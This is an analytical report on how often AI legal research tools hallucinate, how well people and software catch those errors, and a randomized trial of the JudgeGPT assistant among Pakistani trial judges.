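Neither Lexis nor Westlaw appears in the results of Vals AI's legal research benchmark. *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*, an article on a legal technology news site, notes that all the market leaders are missing. At least one major vendor took part but chose not to publish its results, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and those with poor results have more reason to do so, which probably raises the published average score.

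*Benchmarking Legal RAG*, from a Stanford University team, tested Westlaw's survey tool and Lexis+ AI on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law, such as whether a state has a program that lets unemployed people start a business while keeping their benefits. Westlaw's tool answered 58 percent correctly and Lexis+ AI 64 percent.

Westlaw's tool found 91 percent of the provisions that existed, but only half of its "yes" answers were correct, and the rest reported provisions that did not exist. Lexis+ AI found only 29 percent of the provisions, though 69 percent of its "yes" answers were correct. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters of input, so the researchers had to shorten the background to each question, which may have caused some of its errors.

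*Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) reports that human experts outperformed every AI model in a test of finding relevant case law, the reverse of Vals AI's ranking. Models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 invented cases. The age of the models probably explains much of the difference from Vals AI's results.

### A claim-by-claim test on two laws

An August 2026 paper by Das and colleagues gives the most detailed breakdown of error rates so far. They examined eight RAG systems, pairing each of two retrievers with each of four language models. The retrievers were BM25, the keyword formula that JudgeGPT uses, and E5, which searches by meaning. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 and two whose weights anyone can download, Llama3-8B and Mixtral-8x7B. Each system searched either the English text of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European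 Union's privacy law, or the French text of Luxembourg's civil code.

For *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026), the same three researchers had GPT-4 write 317 questions and answers from the two texts, and one legal expert reviewed them all. Software then split each system's answers into claims, the smallest statements that a reader can check separately. A claim counted as hallucinated if neither the reference answer nor the retrieved passages supported it.

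| System | GDPR: claims per answer | GDPR: claim-level rate | GDPR: answer-level rate | Civil code: claims per answer | Civil code: claim-level rate | Civil code: answer-level rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 7.5 | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 6.9 | 4.1% | 15.5% |
| BM25 + Mixtral-8x7B | 10.1 | 3.4% | 20.1% | 6.4 | 16.4% | 41.1% |
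| BM25 + Llama3-8B | 10.6 | 4.6% | 29.5% | 6.1 | 17.9% | 45.8% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 6.2 | 4.9% | 22.0% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 4.3 | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| E5 + Mixtral-8x7B | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% | 4.0 | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| E5 + Llama3-8B | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% | 5.7 | 11.2% | 32.1% |

A court can't judge a system by its language model alone, because the retriever also has a large effect on the results. Replacing BM25 with E5 raised the answer-level rate from 20.1 to 36.2 percent for GPT-5 on the GDPR, but lowered it from 41.1 to 13.7 percent for Mixtral on the civil code.

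BM25 with GPT-4 is the combination closest to JudgeGPT, but these systems each searched a single law instead of a large collection of judgments.

A third-party legal expert wrote another 142 questions, half on each law, which the researchers put to six of the systems. The systems using Llama again did badly, but the best system was now E5 with GPT-4, which had the lowest answer-level rates, at 4.2 percent on the GDPR and 8.5 percent on the civil code. BM25 with GPT-5, which had been the best system on the original civil-code questions at 8.3 percent, rose to 33.8 percent on the new ones. Das and colleagues conclude that their main findings carry over to the new questions. That is fair for the weakest model, but the ranking of the strongest systems, which a court would be choosing between, did not carry over.

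### From wrong statements to wrong answers

Simple arithmetic links the two kinds of rate. Suppose that every claim has the same probability *p* of being wrong, independently of the others. An answer with *n* claims is then free of errors with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and the expected answer-level rate is

$$
1-(1-p)^n
$$

With BM25 and GPT-5 on the GDPR, answers averaged 17.9 claims, and 1.5 percent of claims were wrong. If errors were independent, about 24 percent of answers would contain at least one, but the observed rate was 20.1 percent. With BM25 and Llama3-8B on the civil code, answers averaged 6.1 claims, and 17.9 percent of claims were wrong. The same calculation gives about 70 percent, but only 45.8 percent of answers contained an error. The observed rates are lower because errors cluster. An answer with one wrong claim is likely to contain others, which leaves more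 answers with no errors.

The published claim-level rates slightly distort this comparison because they are averaged across answers, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. Dividing all hallucinated claims by all claims gives 1.9 percent for the GPT-5 system and 15.0 percent for the Llama system. With these rates, the formula predicts answer-level rates of 29 and 63 percent, or roughly 27 and 60 percent after allowing for differences in answer length. The predictions for both systems are still well above the observed rates.

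The Llama system's hallucinated claims were clustered in a minority of its answers. Its 168 answers on the civil code contained 154 hallucinated claims, and 121 of those were in the 44 answers that had two or more. A judge who finds one error in an answer therefore has good reason to distrust the rest of it.

The formula also implies that, at the same error rate per claim, longer answers are more likely to contain an error. If errors were independent, the error rate per claim would have to be below 0.3 percent for 95 percent of 18-claim answers to be free of errors. In the table, BM25 with GPT-4 made fewer errors per claim on the GDPR than BM25 with Mixtral, but a larger share of its answers contained an error, partly because they were longer.

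Answer length probably also explains part of the difference between the 2024 error rates of Westlaw (33 percent) and Lexis+ AI (17 percent). Westlaw's answers were 1.6 times as long. If Lexis+ AI had written answers of that length with the same number of errors per word, its error rate would have risen to about 26 percent, closing a little over half of the gap. This estimate is rough because it ignores any clustering of errors and uses word count to approximate the number of claims.

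The answer-level rate measures how often a judge will receive an answer that needs correction, while the claim-level rate is the share of individual statements that are wrong. At a claim-level rate of 1.9 percent, a judge would have to check about 52 statements, on average, to find one error.

### False premises and the people who ask

One test question asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR contains no such requirement, but many of the systems answered as if it did. The original benchmark has only 13 false-premise questions, too few for reliable rates. BM25 with Mixtral hallucinated on all five of those about the civil code, while BM25 with GPT-5 hallucinated on none.

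The expert's 142 questions are better evidence because they include many more false premises, 26 of them on the GDPR. False-premise questions produced a higher answer-level rate than general research questions in 10 of 12 comparisons across six systems and two laws. With BM25 and GPT-5 on the GDPR, the rate was 30.8 percent for false premises and 15.6 percent for general questions. By contrast, the commercial tools in 2024 did best on false premises, but they searched far larger databases and their graders gave credit for some refusals.

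The benchmark assigns each question to one of three types of user: legal experts, civil officers (public officials with some legal knowledge) and citizens. Citizens' questions had the lowest answer-level hallucination rate in 12 of the 16 combinations of system and law, so the general finding that experts' questions led to fewer hallucinations does not hold for citizens. With BM25 and GPT-5 on the GDPR, the rate was 23.1 percent for experts' questions, 23.4 percent for officials' and zero for citizens'.

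The content of the questions is a likely reason. A typical citizen's question is how old a child must be to consent to data processing, and the answer is a single number. An expert's question is which conditions apply to transferring personal data to a country without an approved level of protection.

The main exceptions were the systems that combined BM25 search with one of the two weaker models. On the civil code, these systems hallucinated in 71 to 80 percent of answers to citizens' questions but only 20 to 26 percent of answers to experts' questions. Everyday wording may be a problem mainly when neither the search nor the model can compensate for it. GPT-4 wrote all of these questions, so the results do not show how the systems would handle confused or incomplete questions from real members of the public.

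### Statutes are easier than case law

Das and colleagues tested their systems only on legislation. A judge's assistant in a common-law country must also identify holdings, determine which of two courts ranks higher, and detect when a later decision has overruled an earlier one, but the tests covered none of these tasks.

For *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) had three models write 189 answers to bar exam questions. A law graduate checked every mention of a statute or precedent. Of 2,575 mentions of statutes, 14.8 percent were false, compared with 66.9 percent of 441 mentions of precedents.

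The models (GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus) were older and had no case database to search, so a court tool with retrieval should do much better on precedents. In runs where the researchers supplied the relevant statutes, the share of false mentions fell for every model, including from 34.7 to 22.8 percent for o3.

The same test shows that a model with a higher error rate can still give better answers overall. Without examples or supplied statutes, o3 had about three times GPT-4o's share of false mentions, but law professors gave o3's answers 29.8 out of 100 and GPT-4o's 16.2. GPT-4o mentioned law 103 times and o3 681 times, so GPT-4o had fewer chances to be wrong but also less legal support for its arguments.

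### Incomplete reference databases

Researchers can measure errors cheaply by having software count the citations that do not appear in a database, but *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows how misleading this count can be. Four commercial models answered 100 questions on Ukrainian law, and software checked whether the statute articles they cited appeared in a database of citations taken from court decisions. When the database held about 467,000 citation records, 15 to 21 percent of the models' citations seemed to be hallucinated. Ten weeks later, the database held 331 million records, and the same method gave a rate of 0.1 to 1.1 percent for the same answers.

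The smaller database was missing whole sections of the law. One answer cited Articles 461 to 466 of the Customs Code, which deal with liability for customs offenses, and the software counted all six as hallucinations. Ovcharov used a separate register of legislation to check 54 citations that the smaller database had failed to match, and every one was real.

Only four citations had no match in the larger database. Two were fabricated, including one to Article 393 of a Housing Code that ends at Article 193. A third was to a real article that no decision in the database had cited. Ovcharov could not classify the fourth, which may refer to a repealed provision.

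In an earlier version of the paper, Ovcharov treated the high rate as a real measure of hallucination. It was close to the 17 to 33 percent that Magesh and colleagues had found by hand, so it looked like independent confirmation. The ranking of the four models also changed when the database grew, although 100 questions were too few to reliably tell any two of them apart in either version.

A court that checks citations against its own collection, or against an incomplete database such as CourtListener, risks flagging real cases as suspect in the same way.

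Human reference answers have gaps too. The answer key in *Benchmarking Legal RAG* came from attorneys at the U.S. Department of Labor, who had missed some state laws. STARA, a research tool that some of the paper's researchers had helped develop, scored 83 percent against the original key and 92 percent after the researchers corrected it. They made these corrections only for STARA, so its 83 percent is the fair figure to compare with Westlaw's 58 percent and Lexis's 64 percent.

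### Software as the grader

Hand grading is slow, so many researchers now use language models to grade answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods on the 2025 entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Three models did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice part, but none passed the written part, in which candidates draft a judgment. The AI graders' marks often differed from the official examining committee's. The paper also cites evidence that AI graders favor long answers and give different scores when their instructions are reworded.

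Das and colleagues tested their own grading software, which runs on GPT-4, against a legal expert's labels. It split answers into claims almost perfectly but was poor at recognizing claims that contradicted the source text. On the GDPR, the expert identified seven contradictions, and the software found one and wrongly flagged about 37 other claims. On the civil code, it found 8 of 24 contradictions.

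This undermines the "strict" rates that Das and colleagues also report, which count only contradictions. A strict rate should never exceed the ordinary rate, since every contradicted claim is also unsupported. But for BM25 with GPT-5 on the civil code, the strict answer-level rate is 16.6 percent and the ordinary rate is 8.3 percent. The researchers' conclusion that GPT-5 contradicts the evidence less often than GPT-4 is doubtful because it rests on these strict rates.

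The definition of a hallucination affects the measured hallucination rate even more than the grader's mistakes do. In the GDPR answers from BM25 with GPT-5, about 50 percent of the claims matched the reference answer and 1.5 percent counted as hallucinated. The remaining 49 percent or so were missing from the reference answer but had support in the retrieved passages. Many of these are probably correct extra details, because this system wrote long answers. Some may be real rules applied to the wrong situation, which a judge would consider errors, but the published rate doesn't count them.

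### Older tests and current models

Nearly all of these rates describe models that are now old. Dahl et al. and Magesh et al. tested systems from 2023 and 2024, and the newest model in the August 2026 paper is GPT-5, from 2025. By late 2026 the leading companies had released several generations of stronger models, so the old rates are a poor guide to how often a new tool will be wrong, and in most cases they are probably too high.

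Current models still differ widely in how often they guess on questions they cannot answer correctly. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), it reported 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

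These rates are shares of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all its answers. A hypothetical model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59 percent of the other ten gives about six wrong answers. One that answers 50 correctly and guesses on 4 percent of the rest gives two wrong answers and leaves 48 questions unanswered. For a court's assistant, the tendency to guess matters most when the retriever has missed the controlling authority. A model that rarely guesses is then more likely to report that it found nothing, so the judge at least knows to keep looking.

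## Experiments on catching the errors

Nearly every court policy on AI relies on someone checking the output before using it. New York's court rules and bar guidance repeatedly call for careful human review, but Williams found no evidence of how often reviewers catch the errors. A written duty to check also doesn't guarantee that anyone will. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 Mississippi case, a lawyer filed hallucinated material even though the lawyer's firm required independent verification of AI output.

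To show whether checking works, an experiment has to measure both how often the checker catches wrong output and how often it accepts correct output, because a checker that rejects everything catches every error but is useless.

### Software that checks citations

The simplest check is whether a cited case exists, and the Free Law Project offers this check for free. Its Citation Lookup page finds cases one citation at a time. Developers can check a whole brief at once against more than 18 million citations, and a connector lets several popular AI assistants search CourtListener directly. Hicks warns that the lookup doesn't check whether a case supports the point it is cited for, which still requires careful reading.

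Liu and colleagues tested whether AI can do that reading. Their benchmark, published in June 2026, has 1,300 entries. Of these, 1,000 are excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022, so a chatbot is unlikely to have written them. The researchers inserted errors into half of the excerpts, for example by changing a page number or replacing a word or two of a quotation with synonyms. The other 300 are language models' descriptions of court holdings, and only 42 of those were free of errors when checked against Westlaw.

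Five models checked 390 of the entries for errors in two settings. In the non-agentic setting, a model saw only the text. In the agentic setting, it could take up to 30 steps, such as looking up a citation, searching the web or reading an opinion, and it kept a record of what it had confirmed. All five found more errors in the agentic setting. GPT-5 did best. Its recall (the share of errors it flagged) rose from 58.2 to 84.4 percent. The researchers also ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the newer model Opus 4.8. The error counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

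| Type of error | Errors in the test | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | 31 | 100% | 94% |
| Case name mismatch | 57 | 100% | 84% |
| False quotation | 42 | 95% | 72% |
| Real case, misrepresented content | 131 | 83% | 66% |
| Wrong page number | 53 | 53% | 4% |
| All | 314 | 84% | 63% |

The paper's abstract gives GPT-5's recall and its F1 score, 55.0 percent, but not its precision, which is the share of flags that point to a real error. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R*, so the missing figure follows from the other two:

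$$
F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}\quad\Rightarrow\quad P=\frac{F_1R}{2R-F_1}=\frac{0.550\times0.844}{2\times0.844-0.550}\approx0.41
$$

The full results confirm this. The GPT-5 system had a precision of 40.8 percent, so a clerk using it would read about 650 flags, of which 265 would be real errors and about 385 would be false alarms. Claude Code had a precision of 76.1 percent. A clerk using it would read only about 260 flags, but Claude Code missed 117 errors, compared with 49 for GPT-5.

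Some false alarms came from gaps in the database. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find. GPT-5 flagged 25 percent of them, Claude Code about 11 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 66 percent. Other flags turned out to be right. The GPT-5 system found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*, and the researchers corrected the answer key.

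Better engineering could probably prevent many of GPT-5's 49 misses. In 18 cases the system ran out of steps before checking the citation, and in 15 it failed in other mechanical ways, such as stopping early or returning output in the wrong format. Stronger models have also come out since. But the excerpts were short, with a median of two citations each, while the longest brief collected for the study had more than 1,000.

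### Support on the cited page

The poor results on page numbers can't be due only to missing data, although Liu and colleagues attribute them largely to the lack of official page breaks in many free copies of opinions. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave 14 model configurations the text of the cited page and asked whether it supported the statement. The models caught 93 to 100 percent of the errors when the citation pointed to an unrelated case. When it pointed to the wrong page of the right case, they caught only 37 to 61 percent in court opinions and 52 to 83 percent in briefs. They tended to approve a page because it was on the same topic.

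A wrong page number does little harm if the case supports the point elsewhere. More worrying for judges, the models missed between 7 and 26 percent of errors when Verma replaced the citation with another case cited earlier in the same opinion. This kind of error resembles a misgrounded citation.

Models that caught more errors often raised more false alarms. On court opinions, GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages, 61 percent, but flagged 35 percent of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37 percent of the wrong pages and flagged only 4 percent of the valid citations. Telling the models explicitly to verify support on the cited page raised both the share of errors caught and the share of valid citations flagged. Perfect scores were not possible, because some altered pages probably supported the statement. When three legal analysts labeled a sample, they agreed with the expected answers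 84 to 88 percent of the time.

### A worked example with 1,000 answers

Suppose a court's AI assistant writes 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and the court runs a checker on every answer. The table uses the Princeton benchmark's recall and precision as if each flag concerned a whole answer.

| | GPT-5 rates | Claude Code rates |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 84 | 63 |
| Wrong answers missed | 16 | 37 |
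| Correct answers flagged | 122 | 20 |
| Flags to read | 206 | 83 |
| Wrong answers among those not flagged | 2.0% | 4.0% |

With GPT-5's rates, the share of wrong answers falls from 10 percent to 1.6 percent if a person reads all 206 flags and judges each correctly. At five minutes per flag, reviewing them takes about 17 hours, compared with 83 hours to check every answer.

The figure of 122 false alarms is probably too low, because precision depends on how common errors are, and about a quarter of the citations in the benchmark contained an error. The GPT-5 system raised roughly 37 false alarms for every 100 correct citations. At that rate, 900 correct answers would produce more than 300 false alarms, and only about one flag in five would point to a real error.

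The 16 missed answers would also be the hardest for a person to catch. In the benchmark, GPT-5 caught every invented case. Of its 49 misses, 25 were wrong page numbers, 22 were misrepresentations of a real case and 2 were false quotations.

The 84 percent also covers only the kinds of error in the benchmark, which doesn't include omitted authorities. If 30 of the 100 wrong answers were wrong because they left out the controlling authority, and the checker looked only at the citations present, it would catch about 59 of the other 70 and miss about 41 wrong answers in total, instead of 16.

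### Law students reviewing default judgments

The best experiment so far on people checking AI output for a court is reported in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), a study done with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. Reviewers had to decide whether debt collection cases met a fixed list of legal requirements. A court can grant a default judgment when the defendant doesn't respond, and only 6 percent of defendants in these cases do. Court staff therefore have to find any defects in a case themselves, with about four minutes to verify more than a dozen points.

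The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to companies that buy unpaid debts. They found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10 percent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32 percent had errors that the company should have corrected before judgment. Research assistants spent an average of 14 minutes auditing each case.

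The team then built a "Default Assistant" on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each requirement, it retrieves pages from the case file, extracts quotations and tables, and confirms that they appear in the file. It then recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied," with links to the highlighted source.

In the experiment, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and reviewed 12 cases each, with a limit of ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Unaided students were right about 88 percent of the time. The assistant raised average accuracy per requirement by 5.3 percentage points, a relative gain of 6.0 percent, and so removed nearly half of the errors. Students with the assistant also needed 25.9 percent less time per requirement.

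| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim filed in time | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% |
| Proof that the defendant agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% |
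| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |

Errors fell by 62 percent on the written-off balance, 48 percent on the debtor's address and 47 percent on the date of last payment. These were the only three requirements with a statistically significant gain in accuracy. To check each one, a reviewer has to search many pages for one fact, and confirming a fact the assistant has already found is much faster.

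Students using the assistant caught most of its mistakes. They accepted a few wrong recommendations on points that unaided students had decided correctly, but the gains from correct recommendations outweighed these errors. On the amount requested, students using the assistant were less accurate than the assistant alone, so they must have overruled some correct recommendations.

Evidence on the most serious defects is limited because they were rare. Only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved a defect that should have prevented judgment. Unaided students rejected 8 of these cases and students with the assistant rejected 9. The assistant helped most clearly with excessive claims, where students caught 17 of 18 with it and 11 of 18 without it.

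The results may not carry over to court staff, who have more experience but less time. The unaided students also had a checklist, which the court's standard procedure doesn't provide, and they were stricter than the court had been. In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the court had rejected none on the grounds studied, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. The benefit in a real court could therefore be larger than in the experiment. But people who use a tool for months may check it less over time, which a four-hour session can't measure. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court.

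### Why a closed file makes omissions easier to find

The Default Assistant has an advantage over a legal research tool because the requirements are known in advance and the evidence is in a file of about 55 pages. If the assistant finds no proof of the last payment, that requirement shows up as unmet. A judge who asks an open legal question has no list of the authorities that the answer should contain.

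*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a tool that creates such a list for witness testimony. A language model extracts the key facts from a transcript, with page and line numbers. The tool then marks each fact as present, partly present or missing in an AI-written summary, and checks the summary's citations. In one example, a summary mentions a $10 million life insurance policy, and the tool marks the citation as insufficient because the cited passage gives the amount but doesn't mention life insurance.

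The tool is a prototype, and Farzi and colleagues report no user tests or detection rates. A language model also writes the list of facts, so the tool will not flag a missing fact if the model overlooked it. The approach suits summaries of a known document better than legal research, where a missing authority could be anywhere in the law.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favorably.

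People who know the task and care about the result may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. All four studies that did not find the bias tested experts on work like their own. Three other studies of this kind did find it, but their evidence was much weaker.

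Studies of judges have mostly examined risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review this research in *Man and Machine* and conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. But in interviews for *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), even judges who said they focused on the details of the case said they often deferred to a pretrial risk score.

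Judges often override risk scores, but they may not be as skeptical of a research tool. A judge who sees a risk score already has the defendant's record and can form an independent opinion, whereas a judge with a research question usually doesn't know the answer and has less to compare the tool's answer with. The judge can check the sources, but that takes extra effort, and requiring extra effort reduced corrections in the labeling experiment.

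Several experiments on AI in legal work have used law students. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues compared o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model, with Vincent AI, a legal tool that uses retrieval. The 127 participants completed six assignments, either without AI or with one of the two tools, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025). The tools improved quality in four of the six assignments, and Vincent AI did not add hallucinations to the work. The result is encouraging for retrieval, but it doesn't show whether the tool made few errors or the students removed them.

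Experience with errors may make people more careful. In a survey of 380 Indian law students, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found that those who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. The reverse is also possible, since students who check more will find more fabrications. Courts can try to teach judges to check before they encounter errors, through training such as the course on using JudgeGPT that Mehmood and colleagues gave to one group of judges.

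### Do citations make an answer safe?

Vendors and developers often present citations as the main safeguard, and some evidence supports this. Worledge and colleagues cite research in which explanations of a model's reasoning made people rely more on wrong answers, while evidence they could check made them rely on wrong answers less. They also cite an experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting of a legal complaint cut working time by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

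The Default Assistant study doesn't isolate the effect of citations. One group of students saw recommendations with citations and the other saw neither, so the recommendations alone might have produced much of the gain. A third group that saw recommendations without citations would have separated the two effects.

Checking also uses up some of the time the tool saves. Williams cites the "verification-value paradox," in which the need to check AI output by hand often leaves little net benefit. The default judgment results show that the benefit depends on the task. With a citation to a highlighted page, confirming a payment date takes seconds, but citations do almost nothing to help confirm that no higher court has ruled differently, which can take as long as doing the research without AI.

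Documents drafted by newer models also take more checking. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting requests to eight versions of ChatGPT released between 2023 and 2025. Newer versions cited more cases per document and chose less famous ones, which are harder to verify. The share of citations that were invented or mismatched fell from around 25 percent with GPT-3.5 to 1.2 percent with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6 percent with GPT-5.1.

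### Who can check

In the United States, thorough checking requires databases that many people can't afford. The federal courts' records system charges by the page, and commercial services can charge up to $100 per search. CourtListener is free, but it is incomplete and has no citator yet. In the Princeton test, 19.9 percent of the opinions the AI systems retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

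Self-represented litigants are the most affected, because they often depend on chatbots for drafting and rarely have a subscription. In New York, they may have the same duty as lawyers to review AI-assisted filings. When they miss an error, the other side, the clerk and the judge have to find it.

In Canada, a free database called CanLII makes it easier to check whether a case exists. The country's lawyers' regulators maintain it, and it contains judgments from all Canadian courts, with generally complete coverage of decisions since 2001. An Ontario tribunal told a litigant that checking takes only "a simple search on CanLII."

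## The randomized trial of JudgeGPT in Pakistan's courts

The trial of JudgeGPT, which Mehmood and colleagues reported in July 2026, is the main evidence on what happens when judges use a legal assistant for months on real cases. Benchmarks and short experiments can't show this. The researchers offered the tool to 1,377 Pakistani trial judges and found that districts with more trained judges closed more cases. They did not report how often the tool's answers were wrong.

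### The groups and the training

About half of Pakistan's trial judges, 1,559 from 118 district courts, volunteered for the trial. Lotteries assigned 1,197 of them to receive JudgeGPT and training in its use. Another 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and 182 controls took the general course without JudgeGPT.

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course | Dates of the course |
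|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training, early volunteers | 487 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT | March–April 2024 |
| Targeted training, early volunteers | 492 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT | September–October 2024 |
| Targeted training, late volunteers | 218 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT | February–April 2025 |
| General training with the tool | 180 | Yes | Technology and law | February–April 2025 |
| Controls | 182 | No | Technology and law | February–April 2025 |

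The targeted course consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures on Zoom over three weeks, with homework and a final project. Judges used JudgeGPT to practice legal research, summarizing and drafting. They saw examples of helpful and problematic answers, and the lecturer repeatedly told them to check the output against the source. The course recommended improving and summarizing text as valuable, low-risk uses. It warned that open-ended legal questions, which are not tied to a specific law or precedent, are especially likely to produce hallucinations. The general course covered legal research tools, machine learning and the biases of AI, but not how to use JudgeGPT.

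Comparing all 1,197 trained judges with the 182 controls mixes the effect of the tool with differences between early and late volunteers. According to the trial's registered design, by Mehmood and colleagues, 979 judges signed up by February 2024, and the first lottery decided only whether they would take the targeted course that spring or in September. The tool then attracted 580 more volunteers, and a lottery in October 2024 divided them among the three arms, so everyone in the two smaller arms signed up late. Before the training, late volunteers rated their confidence in legal research at about 6.2 out of 10, compared with 6.7 for early ones, and they used online legal resources less. Of the trained judges, only the 218 late volunteers among them are a properly randomized match for the controls.

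### How much judges used the tool

Targeted training greatly increased how much judges used the tool. After 40 weeks with it, judges who had taken the targeted course had logged in nearly 60 times and sent more than 200 prompts each. Those who had taken the general course had logged in about 20 times and sent fewer than 50 prompts, a difference Mehmood and colleagues describe as fourfold. Some of this activity was homework, since the targeted course's assignments required judges to use AI. But the gap kept widening long after the three weeks of lectures, and differences between early and late volunteers are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

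Monthly active accounts peaked at 692 in March 2025 and fell to 234 out of 1,531 by May 2026. The paper doesn't explain the decline, but judges may have switched to commercial chatbots, which improved a great deal over those two years.

In the follow-up survey, 55 percent of judges in the control group said they used generative AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. The trial therefore compares JudgeGPT with whatever judges would have used otherwise, often an ordinary chatbot.

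Frequent use was 13 percentage points higher among judges with targeted training. When the trained group includes only the 218 late volunteers, the estimate is about 8 points with a standard error of 7, so chance could explain it. The survey was also answered by 73 percent of judges with targeted training, but only 53 percent of those with general training and the tool, and 58 percent of controls. Mehmood and colleagues calculated how much these uneven response rates could distort the result and found that the effect on frequent use stayed positive, at between 2 and 32 points. Their calculation does not account for the difference between early and late volunteers.

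### What judges asked

A language model sorted 805 judges' logged conversations with JudgeGPT by task. The table gives each task's average share of a judge's conversations.

| Task | Average share |
|---|---|
| Open-ended legal question | 40% |
| Improving the judge's own text | 17% |
| Writing new text | 15% |
| Finding statutes or precedents | 12% |
| Suggesting how to decide a case | 8% |
| Summarizing or answering questions about a supplied document | 4% |
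| Personal and other | 2% |
| Criticizing an argument or draft | 1% |
| Translation | 1% |

One judge asked for a judgment on property whose location the parties disputed, and another asked how to become Pakistan's chief justice. The same model classified an average of 18 percent of each judge's conversations as substantive AI delegation, in which the judge leaves the outcome or the reasons to the tool. In one, a judge asked whether to grant bail to a man whose name the investigating officer had added to a smuggling case.

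Compared with general training, targeted training raised the share of conversations about improving or summarizing text and lowered the share with open-ended legal questions. Judges who took the targeted course were also more likely to decide the outcome themselves and ask JudgeGPT only to write it up. These changes match the advice in the lectures, although homework may again explain some of them.

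Targeted training made the average request safer by lowering the share of open-ended questions, but it almost certainly increased the number of these risky requests. Judges with this training sent about four times as many prompts, so they would have asked fewer open-ended questions in total only if the share had dropped by more than about three-quarters. This is very unlikely, because such questions were still the largest category among the 805 judges, most of whom had probably taken the targeted course.

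### Cases closed

Pakistan publishes the number of cases closed by district and year, not by judge. Mehmood and colleagues therefore calculated the share of each district's judges who received JudgeGPT and targeted training in March 2024. They then tested whether districts with a higher share had a larger increase in closed cases in 2024:

$$
Y_{it}=\beta\,(\text{Share}_i\times\text{Post}_t)+\gamma_i+\theta_t+\Gamma'X_{it}+\varepsilon_{it}
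$$

*Y* is the number of cases that district *i* closed in year *t*, and Post is 1 in 2024 and 0 in 2021 to 2023. *γ* removes permanent differences between districts, and *θ* removes changes that affect every district equally. *X* contains the numbers of sitting judges and vacant posts, and *ε* is the unexplained remainder. *β* is the estimated effect of training all of a district's judges rather than none.

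The estimate of *β* is 9,239 cases a year, with a standard error of 600. In the median district, about 20 percent of judges had received the training, which gives 0.2 × 9,239, or 1,848 additional cases a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1,610 to 2,080. The average district closed 29,201 cases a year, so the increase is 6.3 percent. A few very large districts raise that average. The median district closed 11,731 cases, and for a district of that size, 1,848 more would be an increase of 16 percent.

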